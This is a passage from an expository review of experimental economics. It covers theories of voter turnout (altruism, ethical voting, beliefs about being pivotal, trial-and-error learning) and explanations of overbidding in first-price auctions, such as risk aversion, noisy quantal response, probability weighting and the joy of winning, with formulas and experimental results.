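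The altruism estimate has a different limitation, the small size of the groups. A weight of 0.0025 on every other person's gains produced 25 per cent turnout in the example above of a million citizens. In a party of half a million, that weight makes a pivotal vote more than a thousand times as valuable, but in a party of 26 it raises the value by only 6 per cent. Merlo and Palfrey could not have detected a weight that small, since the standard error of their estimate is larger than 0.0025. An experiment with 51 voters can therefore show no sign of altruism even if the participants are altruistic enough to affect turnout in a mass election.

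Kuo and Wang's minority voters put extra value on a pivotal vote, which suggests that neutral wording does not remove every motive beyond money. Still, turnout in laboratory experiments can exceed the Nash prediction by several percentage points even though duty hardly applies there, so some of the excess in real elections may have nothing to do with duty.

The ethical model looks much better on field data. It did best on the Texas liquor referenda, and Coate and Conlin (2004) report in *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* that its parameter estimates were also reasonable. One explanation is that a dispute over selling alcohol in their town divides neighbors into real groups, whose members share views and put some pressure on one another, whereas strangers in a computer laboratory do not form such groups.

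But the two tests also use different standards. The ethical model matched average turnout in the laboratory too, and the experimenters detected its failure only because they knew the cost of voting. Nobody knows the true cost of voting in a Texas referendum. A model that overstated it several times over could still fit the votes, and researchers could judge the estimate only by their sense of what is reasonable. The Texas results therefore show that the ethical model can reproduce how turnout varies between towns, but not that its estimated voting costs are realistic.

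### Beliefs about being pivotal

Every model discussed so far, except Myatt's and Evren's, assumes that voters know the probability that their vote will matter. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues found that real voters overestimate the chance of a very close race about a hundredfold. In *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, Duffy and Tavits measured such beliefs in an experimental game, where they could check whether the beliefs were accurate and whether people acted on them.

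In each session, 20 students played 20 rounds in two fixed groups of ten. In each round a student could buy a token for 18 cents, and each member of the group with more tokens earned $1. Before the round, students learned which group a random draw had chosen to win a tie. In four sessions, students also stated the probability that their decision would be decisive. They could earn up to 10 cents for accuracy, under a rule that makes an honest answer most profitable for a risk-neutral person. Three other sessions omitted this question.

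With a prize of $1, students should buy a token if they think the probability of being decisive is above 0.18. The table compares this rule with what happened in the sessions where students were asked for their beliefs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average stated probability of being decisive | 0.33 |
| Actual frequency of being decisive | 0.149 |
| Share of stated probabilities above 0.18 | 63% |
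| Share who voted among those above 0.18 | 52% |
| Share who voted among those below 0.18 | 40% |

The students overestimated their influence by a factor of more than two. The gap narrowed with experience, and in one session, where decisive votes were very rare, it had closed by the last two rounds. Duffy and Tavits suspected that their long definition of "decisive" might have inflated the answers, so they used a shorter one in the fourth session, but the answers were just as high.

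Stated beliefs predicted voting, but weakly. With the other variables at typical values, the probability of buying a token rose from 15 per cent for someone who stated 0 to 34 per cent for someone who stated 1. In theory, it should jump from 0 to 100 per cent. A logit rule with this slope has a λ of about 1, far below Levine and Palfrey's 7. Part of the difference may come from inaccurate reporting of beliefs. The most common answers were 0 and 0.5, and people also say 0.5 when they have no idea. If stated beliefs are a poor measure of real ones, the link between real beliefs and voting is stronger than it looks.

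Duffy and Tavits conclude that the pivotal-voter theory fails because people hold mistaken beliefs, not because they respond badly to them. Their figures suggest both are problems, because nearly half of the people who should have voted, given their stated beliefs, abstained. The students still earned about 8 per cent more than they would have if everyone had played a best response to their stated beliefs, because many of those beliefs were inflated and acting on them would have wasted a lot of tokens.

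They also suggest that overestimating the chance of being pivotal might solve the paradox of voter turnout, but in their own experiment it did not raise turnout above the equilibrium level. Turnout averaged 47 per cent in the sessions that elicited beliefs and 39 per cent in those that did not, both below the 50 per cent they predicted. If people had acted on their beliefs with a λ of 7, someone with the average belief of 0.33 would have voted 74 per cent of the time. In mass elections, even a greatly exaggerated chance of being pivotal is usually too small to affect whether someone votes.

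Duffy and Tavits set the cost of voting at 0.18, which makes average turnout in their game weak evidence about noise. If everyone votes half the time, a vote is decisive with probability 0.176, so voting and abstaining pay nearly the same. Logit QRE therefore predicts turnout of about one half at any λ, as does the mixed Nash equilibrium that they used as their benchmark. Turnout was lower in the sessions without belief questions and fell further towards the end, which fits neither prediction.

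A random draw decided which group would win a tie, and its effect on turnout also fits neither theory. The group that would win a tie needs fewer votes, so in the Nash equilibrium its members should vote slightly less often than the other group's, 47 per cent of the time against 53 per cent. In all seven sessions they voted more often. Duffy and Tavits compare this to a bandwagon effect, in which people support the side that is ahead, but suggest that it could be an artefact of keeping the same groups together for 20 rounds.

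### Voters who learn by trial and error

Logit QRE assumes that voters have correct expectations but allows them to make errors when choosing. In *A Behavioral Model of Turnout* (Bendor, Diermeier and Ting, 2003), voters repeat actions that satisfied them and avoid those that disappointed them, without calculating probabilities or forming beliefs.

Each citizen has a propensity, which is her probability of voting in the next election, and an aspiration, which is the payoff she considers good enough. After each election, she becomes more likely to repeat what she just did if her payoff met her aspiration, and less likely if it did not. In the simulations the learning rate is usually 0.1, so the probability p of the action she took rises to p + 0.1(1 − p) if she was satisfied and falls to 0.9p if she was not. Aspirations also drift towards recent payoffs, so repeated wins raise them. Every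 payoff includes a small random shock, and occasionally a citizen fails to adjust.

When voting costs a quarter of the value of winning and each side has 500,000 citizens, about half of the electorate votes in the long run, whatever the initial turnout. To see how participation spreads, suppose that each party has 5,000 members, that each member votes with probability 0.01 and considers a payoff of 0.5 good enough, and that the Democrats win the first election by 50 votes to 49.

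The 4,950 Democrats who stayed home got the prize without voting, so they become even less likely to vote. But their probability of voting was already near zero, so it falls only from 0.01 to 0.009. The 4,951 Republicans who stayed home got nothing, so their probability of staying home drops from 0.99 to 0.891, and their probability of voting rises elevenfold, to 0.109. In the second election about 540 Republicans vote against about 50 Democrats. The Republicans win, and the Democrats who stayed home are now disappointed. Bendor and colleagues call this loser-driven mobilization.

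Turnout levels off near one half because of the adjustment rule. Suppose that whether a citizen is satisfied depends only on who wins, which happens with probability S from her point of view and hardly depends on her vote. Averaging over her two possible actions and the two possible results, her propensity p changes by

0.1 × (1 − S) × (1 − 2p)

per election. This is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above, whatever the value of S. Logit QRE also pulls behavior towards one half, but its pull comes from errors whose frequency depends on their cost. In the learning model the pull comes from the arithmetic of updating, and costs matter much less.

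Fowler, in *Habitual Voting and Behavioral Turnout*, objected that this feature builds the main result into the model. When someone's propensity is 0.1, a success after voting adds 0.09 and a failure subtracts only 0.01, so it takes nine failures to undo one success. Fowler replaced the rule with one that adds or subtracts a fixed 0.1 from the propensity, keeping it between 0 and 1, and left everything else unchanged. The table shows turnout in both versions for an evenly split electorate of 10,000, with logit QRE at λ = 7 for comparison.

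| Cost of voting, as a share of the value of winning | Bendor and colleagues, % | Fowler, % | Logit QRE, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 47 | 43 |
| 0.25 | 48 | 26 | 16 |
| 0.80 | 42 | 6 | 0.5 |

The original model's insensitivity to cost is hard to believe. Fowler found that about a third of its voters keep voting even when the cost exceeds the whole value of winning. Its results on duty are also strange. If voting is worth 0.25 in itself, so that everyone should always vote, turnout is about 75 per cent, because people who vote and lose are disappointed and vote less. If winning is worth nothing, turnout rises to 80 per cent. Bendor and colleagues defend this result by citing psychological findings that external rewards can spoil activities people already enjoy.

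The learning model explains the effect of closeness on turnout better than logit QRE does. When one party has 7,000 members and the other 3,000, turnout is 21 per cent in the larger party and 44 per cent in the smaller one, against about 48 per cent in both when the parties are equal. Members of the larger party get used to winning without voting, and many members of the smaller one get used to losing. At λ = 7, logit QRE has both parties voting at about 15 per cent in such a landslide, hardly less than in a toss-up. The learning model can therefore produce higher turnout in evenly divided districts even though its voters do not consider closeness. That fits the finding that a close poll does not bring voters out, since a poll changes only forecasts, which these voters do not use.

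Fowler's second objection is that real people are more consistent than those in the original model, where nearly everybody is a casual voter, who votes in some elections and skips others. In a panel from the American National Election Studies, with turnout checked against official records, about 70 per cent of respondents voted in all or none of the national elections of 1972, 1974 and 1976. If their choices had been independent from one election to the next, 25 per cent would have done so. Fowler also compared the models with the records of about 2,000 residents of South Bend, Indiana, more than half of whom always or never voted. Over six general elections, 4 per cent of the simulated citizens in the original model always or never voted, against 35 per cent under Fowler's rule.

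Fowler did not apply this test to logit QRE, but the panel is just as hard for logit QRE to explain if the payoff shocks are new at every election. The model easily produces habitual abstainers, since a person with a high cost rarely votes, but it has trouble producing habitual voters. In a large electorate, anyone whose net cost is positive votes less than half the time, so fewer than one in eight such people would vote three times running. Yet 41 per cent of the panel voted in all three elections. At least a third of the respondents must therefore have had a net cost of zero or less, or payoff shocks that lasted from one election to the next, which would amount to a sense of duty.

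Repeated laboratory elections can also distinguish the theories. With a fixed λ, logit QRE predicts the same probability of voting in every round, regardless of what happened in the last one. In the learning models, a person who voted and won, or abstained and lost, becomes more likely to vote. Shikano and Kittel (2016), in *Dynamics of Voting Propensity*, compared the two learning rules in an experiment and found mixed results that favored the version with habitual voters and abstainers.

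Other experiments support the same conclusion. In Schram and Sonnemans's winner-take-all elections, where voting cost two fifths of the prize, turnout ended at about 25 per cent. The original learning model predicts turnout above 40 per cent, whereas Fowler's rule allows turnout as low as 25 per cent. In Duffy and Tavits's game, having voted in the previous round predicted voting more strongly than a change in belief from certainty that a vote could not matter to certainty that it would. All the students faced the same cost, so logit QRE with new shocks each round gives no reason to expect this. The pattern could reflect habit or lasting differences between people.

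Loser-driven mobilization has less support. Duffy and Tavits found that winning or losing the previous round had no significant effect on voting. Their test was not ideal, because in the learning model a win encourages those who voted and discourages those who abstained, so averaging over both groups could hide the two effects. Kuo and Wang's participants raised their cutoffs after rounds in which they had been pivotal. Neither learning rule can explain this, because under both rules voters respond only to the payoff they received, not to whether their own vote produced it.

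## An auction experiment that varied the cost of mistakes

Noise alone raises turnout in large elections, but it doesn't obviously explain why most bids in a first-price auction are too high. Economists first attributed overbidding to risk aversion, and nearly two decades passed before anyone ran an experiment designed to measure risk aversion and noise together.

### Overbidding as caution

In 1982 James Cox, Bruce Roberson and Vernon Smith found that the winning bids in a series of laboratory auctions were significantly higher than the risk-neutral Nash bids. A bidder who dislikes risk has a reason to bid that way, giving up some of the profit from winning to reduce the chance of getting nothing.

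Suppose that a profit of x gives a bidder utility x^(1−r). At r = 0 the bidder cares only about expected money. At r = 0.5 utility is the square root of profit, so a profit of $4 is worth only twice as much as a profit of $1. The best bid comes from the same calculation as for risk-neutral bidders, with values uniformly distributed from zero and each rival bidding a fixed fraction of his value. The one change is that a bid one per cent higher lowers the utility of a win by (1 − r) × b/(v − b) per cent instead of b/(v − b) per cent. Setting this loss equal to the n − 1 per cent gain in the chance of winning gives

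b = (n − 1)/(n − r) × v.

With r = 0 this is the risk-neutral Nash bid. With two bidders and r = 0.5 it is two thirds of value instead of half, so someone who values the item at $80 bids about $53 instead of $40. The same r raises the bid from 75 to 86 per cent of value with four bidders, and only from 90 to 95 per cent with ten. In Guarino's two-person auctions, bids rose by about 65 cents for each extra dollar of value, which would require an r of about 0.46. But Guarino paid bidders in lottery tickets, which should have made r irrelevant.

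The formula works even if some bidders are more cautious than others. Its derivation requires only that the chance of beating a rival be proportional to one's own bid, which is true whatever fraction of his value the rival bids. This proportionality fails near the top of the range. If four bidders have values of up to $10, a risk-neutral rival never bids more than $7.50, so bidding above $7.50 does not improve the chance of beating him. A bidder with r = 0.25 bids 80 per cent of value and reaches $7.50 at a value of about $9.38. For higher values, bids rise more slowly than the formula implies.

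Cox, Smith and Walker (1988), in *Theory and Individual Behavior of First-Price Auctions*, allowed r to differ between bidders because the ratio of bid to value varied from person to person. Their 47 experiments generally supported this version of the theory and did not support the simpler one in which everybody has the same r. One result did not fit, because the formula describes a line through zero and too many subjects had fitted lines that started clearly above or below zero.

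Some of this came from what the researchers call throwaway bids. When values ran up to $10, a minority of subjects did not seem to take the auction seriously if they drew a value below about $2. They bid nothing, close to their full value, or occasionally more than it. Whatever they bid, they were unlikely to win or lose much. Throwaway bids resemble the errors that quantal response theory predicts when little money is at stake, but at first nobody used them to explain overbidding in general.

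### Are the errors too cheap to count?

Harrison (1989) argued in *Theory and Misbehavior of First-Price Auctions* that researchers should judge deviations from the predicted bid by the expected earnings the bidder loses, not by their size. By that standard, Harrison concluded, the evidence was too weak to reject the simple Nash models.

With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, a bid b of up to 1/2 wins with probability 2b if the rival bids half his value. The expected profit is 2b(v − b), which can be rewritten as

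v²/2 − 2d²,

where d is the distance between b and the Nash bid v/2. Even someone who bids two thirds of his value instead of half gives up only one ninth of the expected profit, provided that his value is at most 0.75. Economists call this the flat-maximum critique, because expected profit hardly changes near its peak.

In a comment on Harrison's article, Cox, Smith and Walker (1992) objected to his use of the median loss in each experiment. With several bidders, someone with a middling value rarely wins, so even a poor bid costs him little on average. In a Nash auction with four bidders and values of up to $100, for example, someone with a value of $50 expects to earn $1.56, and someone with a value of $95 expects to earn $20.36. An error of a given percentage costs the high-value bidder thirteen times as much, and high-value bidders usually set the price. Daniel Friedman pointed out in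 1992 that Harrison's reasoning would also excuse groups of four or more people who bid at random between zero and their own values.

Losses over a whole experiment were also nontrivial. In one series, subjects earned $22.48 per experiment on average, while risk-neutral bidding would have earned them $48.42. In an experiment with five bidders, 20 auctions and higher payoffs, the figures were $42.30 and $119.28. These gaps probably overstate what any one person could have gained by bidding less. If the benchmark assumes that everyone bids the Nash amount, part of the shortfall comes from rivals' high bids, which a single bidder cannot change.

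A better test is to raise the stakes. Cox and colleagues multiplied the winner's profit by three, and Smith and Walker later multiplied it by as much as 20. Bids stayed significantly above the risk-neutral level throughout. Tripling the payoffs had no significant effect, and the larger increases moved bids slightly but not significantly further from the risk-neutral level. This matches the risk-aversion model, which predicts that bids will not change. Under the utility function x^(1−r), multiplying every profit by 20 multiplies the utility of every possible win by the same number, which leaves the best bid the same.

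The logit rule with a fixed λ instead predicts that bids in the two-bidder auction follow a bell-shaped distribution around the Nash bid, as long as they stay away from zero and the rival's highest bid. The probability of a bid is proportional to exp(−2λd²), where d is its distance from the Nash bid, so the standard deviation is 1/(2√λ). Multiplying the stakes by 20 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 20, which makes the standard deviation about four and a half times smaller. If overbidding came only from cheap errors, it should have shrunk as errors became more expensive.

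Cox and colleagues also noticed a gap in Harrison's critique. Someone who maximises expected money does so "however flat is the payoff hill". Small losses can explain a mistake only if something besides money affects the choice, such as the effort of working out the best bid. Harrison did not model this other influence, but quantal response equilibrium does. Turocy and Cason (2015), in *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions*, describe it as a way to formalise Harrison's argument.

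Friedman's main objection was that low-cost errors should produce as much underbidding as overbidding, because the loss of 2d² is the same in both directions. Adding bidders does not make noise a better explanation of overbidding. With four bidders and values of up to $100, a bidder with a value of $80 and a Nash bid of $60 gives up $2.11 of expected profit by bidding $70 and $1.35 by bidding $50. Noise would therefore, if anything, push bids down slightly.

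Noise does show up in how much bids vary. In 1992, John Kagel and Alvin Roth calculated how far bids deviated from the risk-neutral prediction as a proportion of that prediction. The deviations were largest for the lowest fifth of values and smaller for higher ones. Logit errors would produce this pattern, because their spread in the two-bidder auction is about the same in dollars at every value and so is larger relative to a small bid. Cox and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to throwaway bids. Smith and Walker derived a similar prediction from a model in which people think harder when more is at stake.

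### Two treatments with the same Nash bids

If bidding too much and bidding too little are equally costly, noise cannot explain overbidding. Testing noise as an explanation therefore requires making these costs unequal, as Friedman had suggested. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) did this in *Quantal Response Equilibrium and Overbidding in Private-Value Auctions*, using two treatments with the same Nash bids. Bidding too little costs less than bidding too much in one treatment, and more in the other. An early version of the paper circulated in 1999 as *Taking the Flat Maximum Critique Seriously*.

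Two bidders compete in each auction, and bids must be whole numbers. In the low-value treatment each bidder's value is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 11. In the high-value treatment it is equally likely to be 0, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 12. In both treatments the Nash bids for the six values, from lowest to highest, are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

A rival who plays Nash is equally likely to make each of the six bids, and a coin toss settles ties, so a bid of 2 wins with probability 2/6 + 1/12, or 5/12. The table shows the expected profit for a bidder with a value of 4 in the low-value treatment and one with a value of 5 in the high-value treatment.

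| Bid | Chance of winning | Expected profit, value 4 | Expected profit, value 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 3/12 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 (Nash) | 5/12 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 7/12 | 0.58 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 9/12 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11/12 | −0.92 | 0 |

Both bidders should bid 2. For the bidder with a value of 4, bidding 1 instead costs 0.08 and bidding 3 costs 0.25. For the bidder with a value of 5, bidding 1 costs 0.25 and bidding 3 costs 0.08. The same two costs apply at every value with a Nash bid between 1 and 4, so the asymmetry holds for most values in each treatment. It is weaker or absent at the highest values. With a value of 11, bidding one too little costs 0.25 and bidding one too much costs 0.50, and with a value of 12 either mistake costs 0.42.

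With these costs and λ = 4, the logit rule predicts that, against a Nash opponent, the bidder with a value of 5 bids too much 38 per cent of the time and too little 18 per cent of the time. For the bidder with a value of 4, the percentages are reversed.

In logit QRE the opponent also makes errors, which strengthens the asymmetry. In the low-value treatment, for example, noisy opponents bid a little less on average, so low bids win more often. In logit QRE with λ = 4 and risk-neutral bidders, about 12 per cent of bids in the low-value treatment are above the Nash bid and about 40 per cent are below it, averaged over the five positive values. In the high-value treatment, about 40 per cent are above and about 16 per cent are below.

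### Overbidding in both treatments

Subjects overbid in both treatments, and did so more often in the high-value treatment, where overbidding cost less. Noisy bidding would produce a difference in this direction, but in the low-value treatment it should mostly have led to bids that were too low, not too high.

Extremely noisy choice could still produce overbidding in the low-value treatment. If λ is close to zero, people bid almost at random, and a random bid is usually above the Nash bid of someone with a low value. But bids would also scatter over the whole range, many of them above the bidder's own value. No single λ makes errors frequent enough to cause general overbidding while keeping bids near the Nash line.

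Goeree and colleagues therefore estimated a model with two parameters, noise and r, in which players judge a bid by its expected utility instead of its expected profit. Consider the same two bidders when r = 0.5. The bidder with a value of 4 gets a utility of 1.41 from winning with a bid of 2 and a utility of 1 from winning with a bid of 3. Multiplied by the chances of winning, these give expected utilities of 0.589 and 0.583. The mistake of bidding 3 instead of 2 lowers this bidder's expected profit by 0.25 but lowers expected utility by only 0.006. Bidding 1 gives an expected utility of only 0.433. For the bidder with a value of 5, a bid of 3 is now the best choice.

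Against a Nash opponent at λ = 4 (now measured per unit of utility), the bidder with a value of 4 bids too much 38 per cent of the time and too little 26 per cent of the time. The bidder with a value of 5 bids too much 64 per cent of the time and too little 13 per cent of the time. As in the experiment, overbidding is therefore more common than underbidding in both treatments, and it is more common in the high-value treatment than in the low-value one.

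The two estimated parameters were highly significant and similar across treatments, and the model closely matched both the average bids and their distribution. The two treatments push errors in opposite directions, so if the noise parameter were capturing some unrelated cause of overbidding, its estimates should have differed between the treatments. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, judged that the model gives "a sensible, unified explanation" of the bids and of the difference between treatments.

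However, cautious bidders who never made an error would also overbid more in the high-value treatment, which weakens the difference between treatments as evidence for noise. Against a Nash opponent, a bidder with a value of 5 prefers a bid of 3 to a bid of 2 if his r is above about 0.17, whereas a bidder with a value of 4 prefers it only if his r is above about 0.51. If people's r varied around, say, 0.4, many would raise their bids in the high-value treatment and few in the low-value one. This is because the step from 2 to 3 costs less money when the value is 5, which is also why noisy bidders would make that error more often.

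Risk aversion cannot explain bids below the Nash level, because a risk-averse player who makes no errors never bids less than a risk-neutral one against the same opponents. Variation in r can explain why different people make different bids above the Nash level, but bids below it require noise or some people who enjoy risk. The close fit to the whole distribution of bids is therefore better evidence for noise than the comparison of averages is.

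### A choice rule based on ratios

According to Crawford, the estimated model used a power form of quantal response instead of the logit form. Goeree and colleagues, in their 2018 introduction to the theory, describe this rule as raising each option's expected payoff to the power λ and dividing by the sum of these terms over all options to get the option's probability. A bid with a 10 per cent lower expected payoff than another is therefore less likely by the same factor whether the payoffs are in cents or in thousands of dollars. The λ in this rule has no units, so it is not comparable with a logit λ.

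The two rules make similar predictions for the pair of bidders above. If λ = 5 in the power rule and both are risk neutral, the bidder with a value of 5 bids too much 37 per cent of the time and too little 16 per cent. The bidder with a value of 4 bids too much 10 per cent of the time and too little 34 per cent. So the conclusion that noise alone cannot explain the results of the low-value treatment does not depend on the logit formula.

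The power rule and the logit rule differ when the stakes change. The power rule depends on payoff ratios, so multiplying all payoffs by 20 leaves its choice probabilities unchanged. That agrees with the experiments in which higher stakes hardly affected bids, which the logit rule with a fixed λ has trouble explaining. But under the power rule, noise is a weaker answer to Harrison's concern, because raising the reward would not make people more careful.

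The power rule also gives zero probability to a bid equal to the bidder's value, because the expected profit is zero. It is undefined for bids above value, because the expected profit is negative. The logit rule gives both kinds of bid a positive probability. At λ = 4, a risk-neutral bidder with a value of zero, playing against a Nash opponent, would bid more than zero and risk a loss 29 per cent of the time.

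### Why misjudged probabilities look like risk aversion

Bidders might overbid because they misjudge their chance of winning. Economists model this with a weighting function, which turns the true probability P of winning into the weight a person gives it when choosing. A person who underweights moderate chances of winning will bid more to raise them.

Suppose that a risk-neutral bidder treats a probability P as if it were P^a, with a above 1. He then chooses the bid that maximises

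P^a × (v − b).

A risk-averse bidder who judges probabilities correctly maximises

P × (v − b)^(1−r).

Raising the second expression to the power 1/(1 − r) does not change the ranking of bids, and gives P^(1/(1−r)) × (v − b), which is the first expression with a = 1/(1 − r). A bidder with r = 0.5 therefore ranks bids exactly as a risk-neutral bidder would who squares the probability of winning, treating an even chance as one in four.

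Under the power rule, the two bidders have identical choice probabilities, errors included, if the risk-averse bidder's exponent is 1/(1 − r) times the misjudging bidder's. No number of bids from an auction of this kind can therefore separate the two explanations under that rule. Under the logit rule the match is only approximate, because logit errors depend on the size of utility differences, which change when the whole expression is squared.

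The equivalence depends on every bid in a first-price auction being a gamble between one prize and nothing. Risk aversion makes a bidder value larger prizes relatively less, and probability weighting makes a bidder value less likely prizes relatively less. A larger prize always comes with a smaller probability, so both push the bidder towards the safer gamble. Turocy and Cason conclude that first-price auctions are poorly suited to telling the two apart.

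A weighting function need not be a power function, so the data could have favored a different shape. Psychologists usually find an inverted S, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. In a common version, from Drazen Prelec, a person treats a chance of 10 per cent as about 18 per cent and a chance of 90 per cent as about 79 per cent. Doubling a chance from 10 to 20 per cent raises its weight only from about 18 to about 26 per cent. Bidders with low values would therefore have little reason to raise their bids and would tend to bid less than the Nash amount, while bidders with high values would tend to bid more than the Nash amount.

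The probability weighting curve that best fitted the experiment was, according to the working paper, "essentially equivalent to risk aversion in this context", rather than an inverted S. The data therefore rule out the most familiar account of misjudged probabilities, but they do not show whether bidders dislike risk or are pessimistic about winning.

### Joy of winning

People may also like to win for its own sake. Cox and colleagues had included this in their theory before, as part of an attempt to explain why some fitted bidding lines did not pass through zero. In their extended model a bidder gets an extra benefit w from winning and loses a threshold amount t, which represents the smallest profit that he finds worth the trouble. When rivals bid fixed fractions of their values, the best bid becomes

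b = (n − 1)/(n − r) × (v + w − t),

or zero if v + w is less than t. A joy of winning raises the whole line, and a threshold lowers it and produces bids of zero at low values.

To test the formula, Cox and colleagues added a lump sum to the winner's profit in some auctions and subtracted a fee in others, in effect setting w and t themselves. Subjects bid against computers, so they did not have to guess how others would respond. In 35 of 45 cases the fitted line moved in the predicted direction. This shows that people respond to a payment for winning, but not that they feel a joy of winning without one.

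Joy of winning is a strong rival explanation in the Goeree experiment because each positive value in the high-value treatment happens to be exactly one unit above its counterpart in the low-value treatment. A bidder in the low-value treatment who gets one extra unit of pleasure from winning therefore faces the payoffs of the high-value treatment, where overbidding reduces the expected payoff only slightly. The table shows the percentage of bids above and below the Nash bid under each of the three models, at λ = 4 and against a Nash opponent.

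| Value (treatment) | Noise alone: above, below | Noise and r = 0.5: above, below | Noise and a joy of winning of 1: above, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (low) | 18, 38 | 38, 26 | 38, 18 |
| 5 (high) | 38, 18 | 64, 13 | 62, 6 |
| 11 (low) | 9, 26 | 51, 16 | 14, 14 |
| 12 (high) | 14, 14 | 57, 12 | 20, 7 |

For middle values, risk aversion and joy of winning predict nearly the same amount of overbidding. Their predictions differ at high values, where the joy of winning, a fixed bonus of 1, matters little to a bidder who already stands to gain 6 or 7. Risk aversion still predicts overbidding there, because it makes such a bidder give up part of a large profit for a better chance of winning.

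They also differ for bidders with the lowest values. A bonus of 1 for winning gives a bidder whose value is zero a reason to bid, and at λ = 4 he bids more than zero 46 per cent of the time. If values are continuous and two bidders both get a bonus w from winning, the equilibrium bid is w plus half the bidder's value, so anyone whose value is below 2w bids more than the item is worth to him. None of the 600 bids that Rezende analysed was above the bidder's own value.

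Goeree and colleagues found that a model with noisy bidding and a joy of winning fits their data reasonably well, but significantly worse than one with noisy bidding and risk aversion. Their joy-of-winning model assumes that the joy is the same for everyone and at every value. If people instead enjoyed winning more when the prize was larger, they would bid much more like risk-averse bidders, and the two explanations would be hard to tell apart.

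## Experiments that separate the rival explanations of overbidding

Goeree and colleagues needed only noise and a risk parameter, r, to fit their bids, but r could be standing in for some other motive. In the standard auction with evenly spread values, a risk-averse bidder bids exactly like someone who underestimates his chance of winning. Regret can have the same effect. Suppose that a bidder who loses to a bid below his own value feels regret worth α times the profit he missed. Narrowly beating a rival then earns him v − b and also spares him a regret of α(v − b), so his best bid satisfies

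b/(v − b) = (n − 1)(1 + α).

For a risk-averse bidder, the right-hand side is (n − 1)/(1 − r). With two bidders, a person with r = 0.5, a person who squares his chance of winning, and a person with α = 1 all bid two thirds of their value.

Average bids in ordinary auctions cannot show which explanation of overbidding is right. To separate the explanations, experimenters have to change something that matters under one but not the others, such as the amount of luck in the payoffs or what bidders learn after the auction.

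### Taking the risk out

The oldest way to remove risk aversion is to pay people in lottery tickets, as Guarino did. But Reinhard Selten, Abdolkarim Sadrieh and Klaus Abbink found in 1999 that people paid in tickets deviated more from risk-neutral choices than people paid in money. The overbidding in Guarino's auctions is therefore weaker evidence against risk aversion than it seems.

Kirchkamp, Reiss and Sadrieh (2006), in *A pure variation of risk in private-value auctions*, reduced the risk that bidders faced. Students in Magdeburg bid against each other in pairs for items worth between 50 and 100 points. Each student entered bids for six possible values, and the computer filled in the bits in between. It then ran 50 auctions between them, drawing new values each time. Some students earned the profit from one of these auctions, picked at random, and others earned the profits from all 50.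 Luck mostly averages out over 50 auctions, so even a bidder with r = 0.9, who would bid close to his full value if paid for one auction, should bid almost the risk-neutral amount when paid for all 50.

| Value | Risk-neutral Nash bid | Average bid, one auction paid | Average bid, 50 auctions paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 55.1 | 52.6 |
| 70 | 60 | 63.8 | 60.8 |
| 80 | 65 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| 90 | 70 | 80.4 | 75.9 |
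| 100 | 75 | 88.5 | 83.0 |

Paying for all 50 auctions lowered bids at every value and cut total overbidding by 40 per cent. Kirchkamp and colleagues measured total overbidding as the area between a student's bids and the Nash line. Paying for ten auctions reduced overbidding as much as paying for 50, which suggests that ten had already removed nearly all the risk that mattered. As a check, they repeated the experiment with second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid and the best bid is one's own value regardless of one's attitude to risk. The number of paid auctions made no significant difference in these auctions.

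Risk aversion therefore explains a good part of the overbidding, but less than half of it. With 50 auctions paid, students with a value of 100 still bid 83 on average. Against opponents who followed the average bids in the table, they would have earned most by bidding about 72, and bidding 83 cost them about 13 per cent of their expected profit. The rest of the overbidding could come from students underestimating their chance of winning, which paying for more auctions would not correct. It could also come from students thinking about each auction on its own and so overlooking that being paid for 50 reduces their risk. Either way, an r estimated from ordinary auctions probably overstates how much people dislike risk.

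Students with the lowest value, 50, bid too low, averaging about 46 when one auction counted and about 44 when all 50 auctions did. Like the throwaway bids in earlier auctions, these bids cost the students almost nothing, whereas a bid above 50 could have lost them money. Logit errors can explain the low bids, but risk aversion cannot.

### Telling bidders about their rivals

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2005), in *Asymmetric Information about Rivals' Types in Standard Auctions*, varied risk by changing what bidders knew. Groups of four bid in three auctions with the same values, which ranged from 0 to 100. Each bidder knew only his own value in the first auction, learned one rival's value before the second, and learned everybody's values before the third. Bidders saw no results until all three auctions were over.

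In the opening auction the risk-neutral Nash bid is three quarters of one's value. Someone who then learns that his partner has a lower value has only the two outsiders to worry about, so he bids two thirds of his value, or the partner's value if that is higher. When everyone knows all four values, the person with the highest value has no risk to avoid, because he needs only to match the second-highest value or bid one point more.

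The 40 students in the first-price sessions followed this pattern. They bid about 79 per cent of their value in the opening auction, against a prediction of 75, and about 70 per cent after learning one rival's value, against a prediction of 67. In the last auction, the top bidder's average bid matched the second-highest value almost exactly. The students overbid only when they faced uncertainty, as risk aversion implies. Joy of winning should have raised bids in the last auction too, because rivals would have bid more than the item was worth to them and forced the top bidder to bid higher, but 92 per cent of rivals' bids were no higher than their values.

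Noise on its own does not fit the last auction well either. If the runner-up bids his value of 60, someone with a value of 80 earns 19 points by bidding 61, 14 points by bidding 66 and nothing by bidding 56. Because bidding too low loses more than bidding too high, errors should raise the average bid. They did not, although runners-up often bid somewhat less than their values, so bidding too low reduced earnings by less than in this example.

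The overbidding in these auctions implies an r of about 0.2, whereas Goeree and colleagues found about 0.5. If r described a stable attitude to risk, it should carry over from one task to another. In 2000 Mark Isaac and Duncan James estimated r for the same people from first-price auctions and from a task in which the participants priced a gamble. The two estimates differed, and so did the order in which they ranked people. An estimate of r from auctions is therefore a poor predictor of how the same person will treat other risks.

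### Caution or misjudged chances

Some misjudgments of probability lead to exactly the same bids as risk aversion, but the inverted-S pattern that psychologists usually find does not. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker (2022), in *Separating probability weighting and risk aversion in first-price auctions*, looked for both risk aversion and the inverted S in the same people. They recruited 208 Americans online to bid against a computer. The computer's bid was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 points and a ceiling of 300 in one auction and 400 or 500 in the other.

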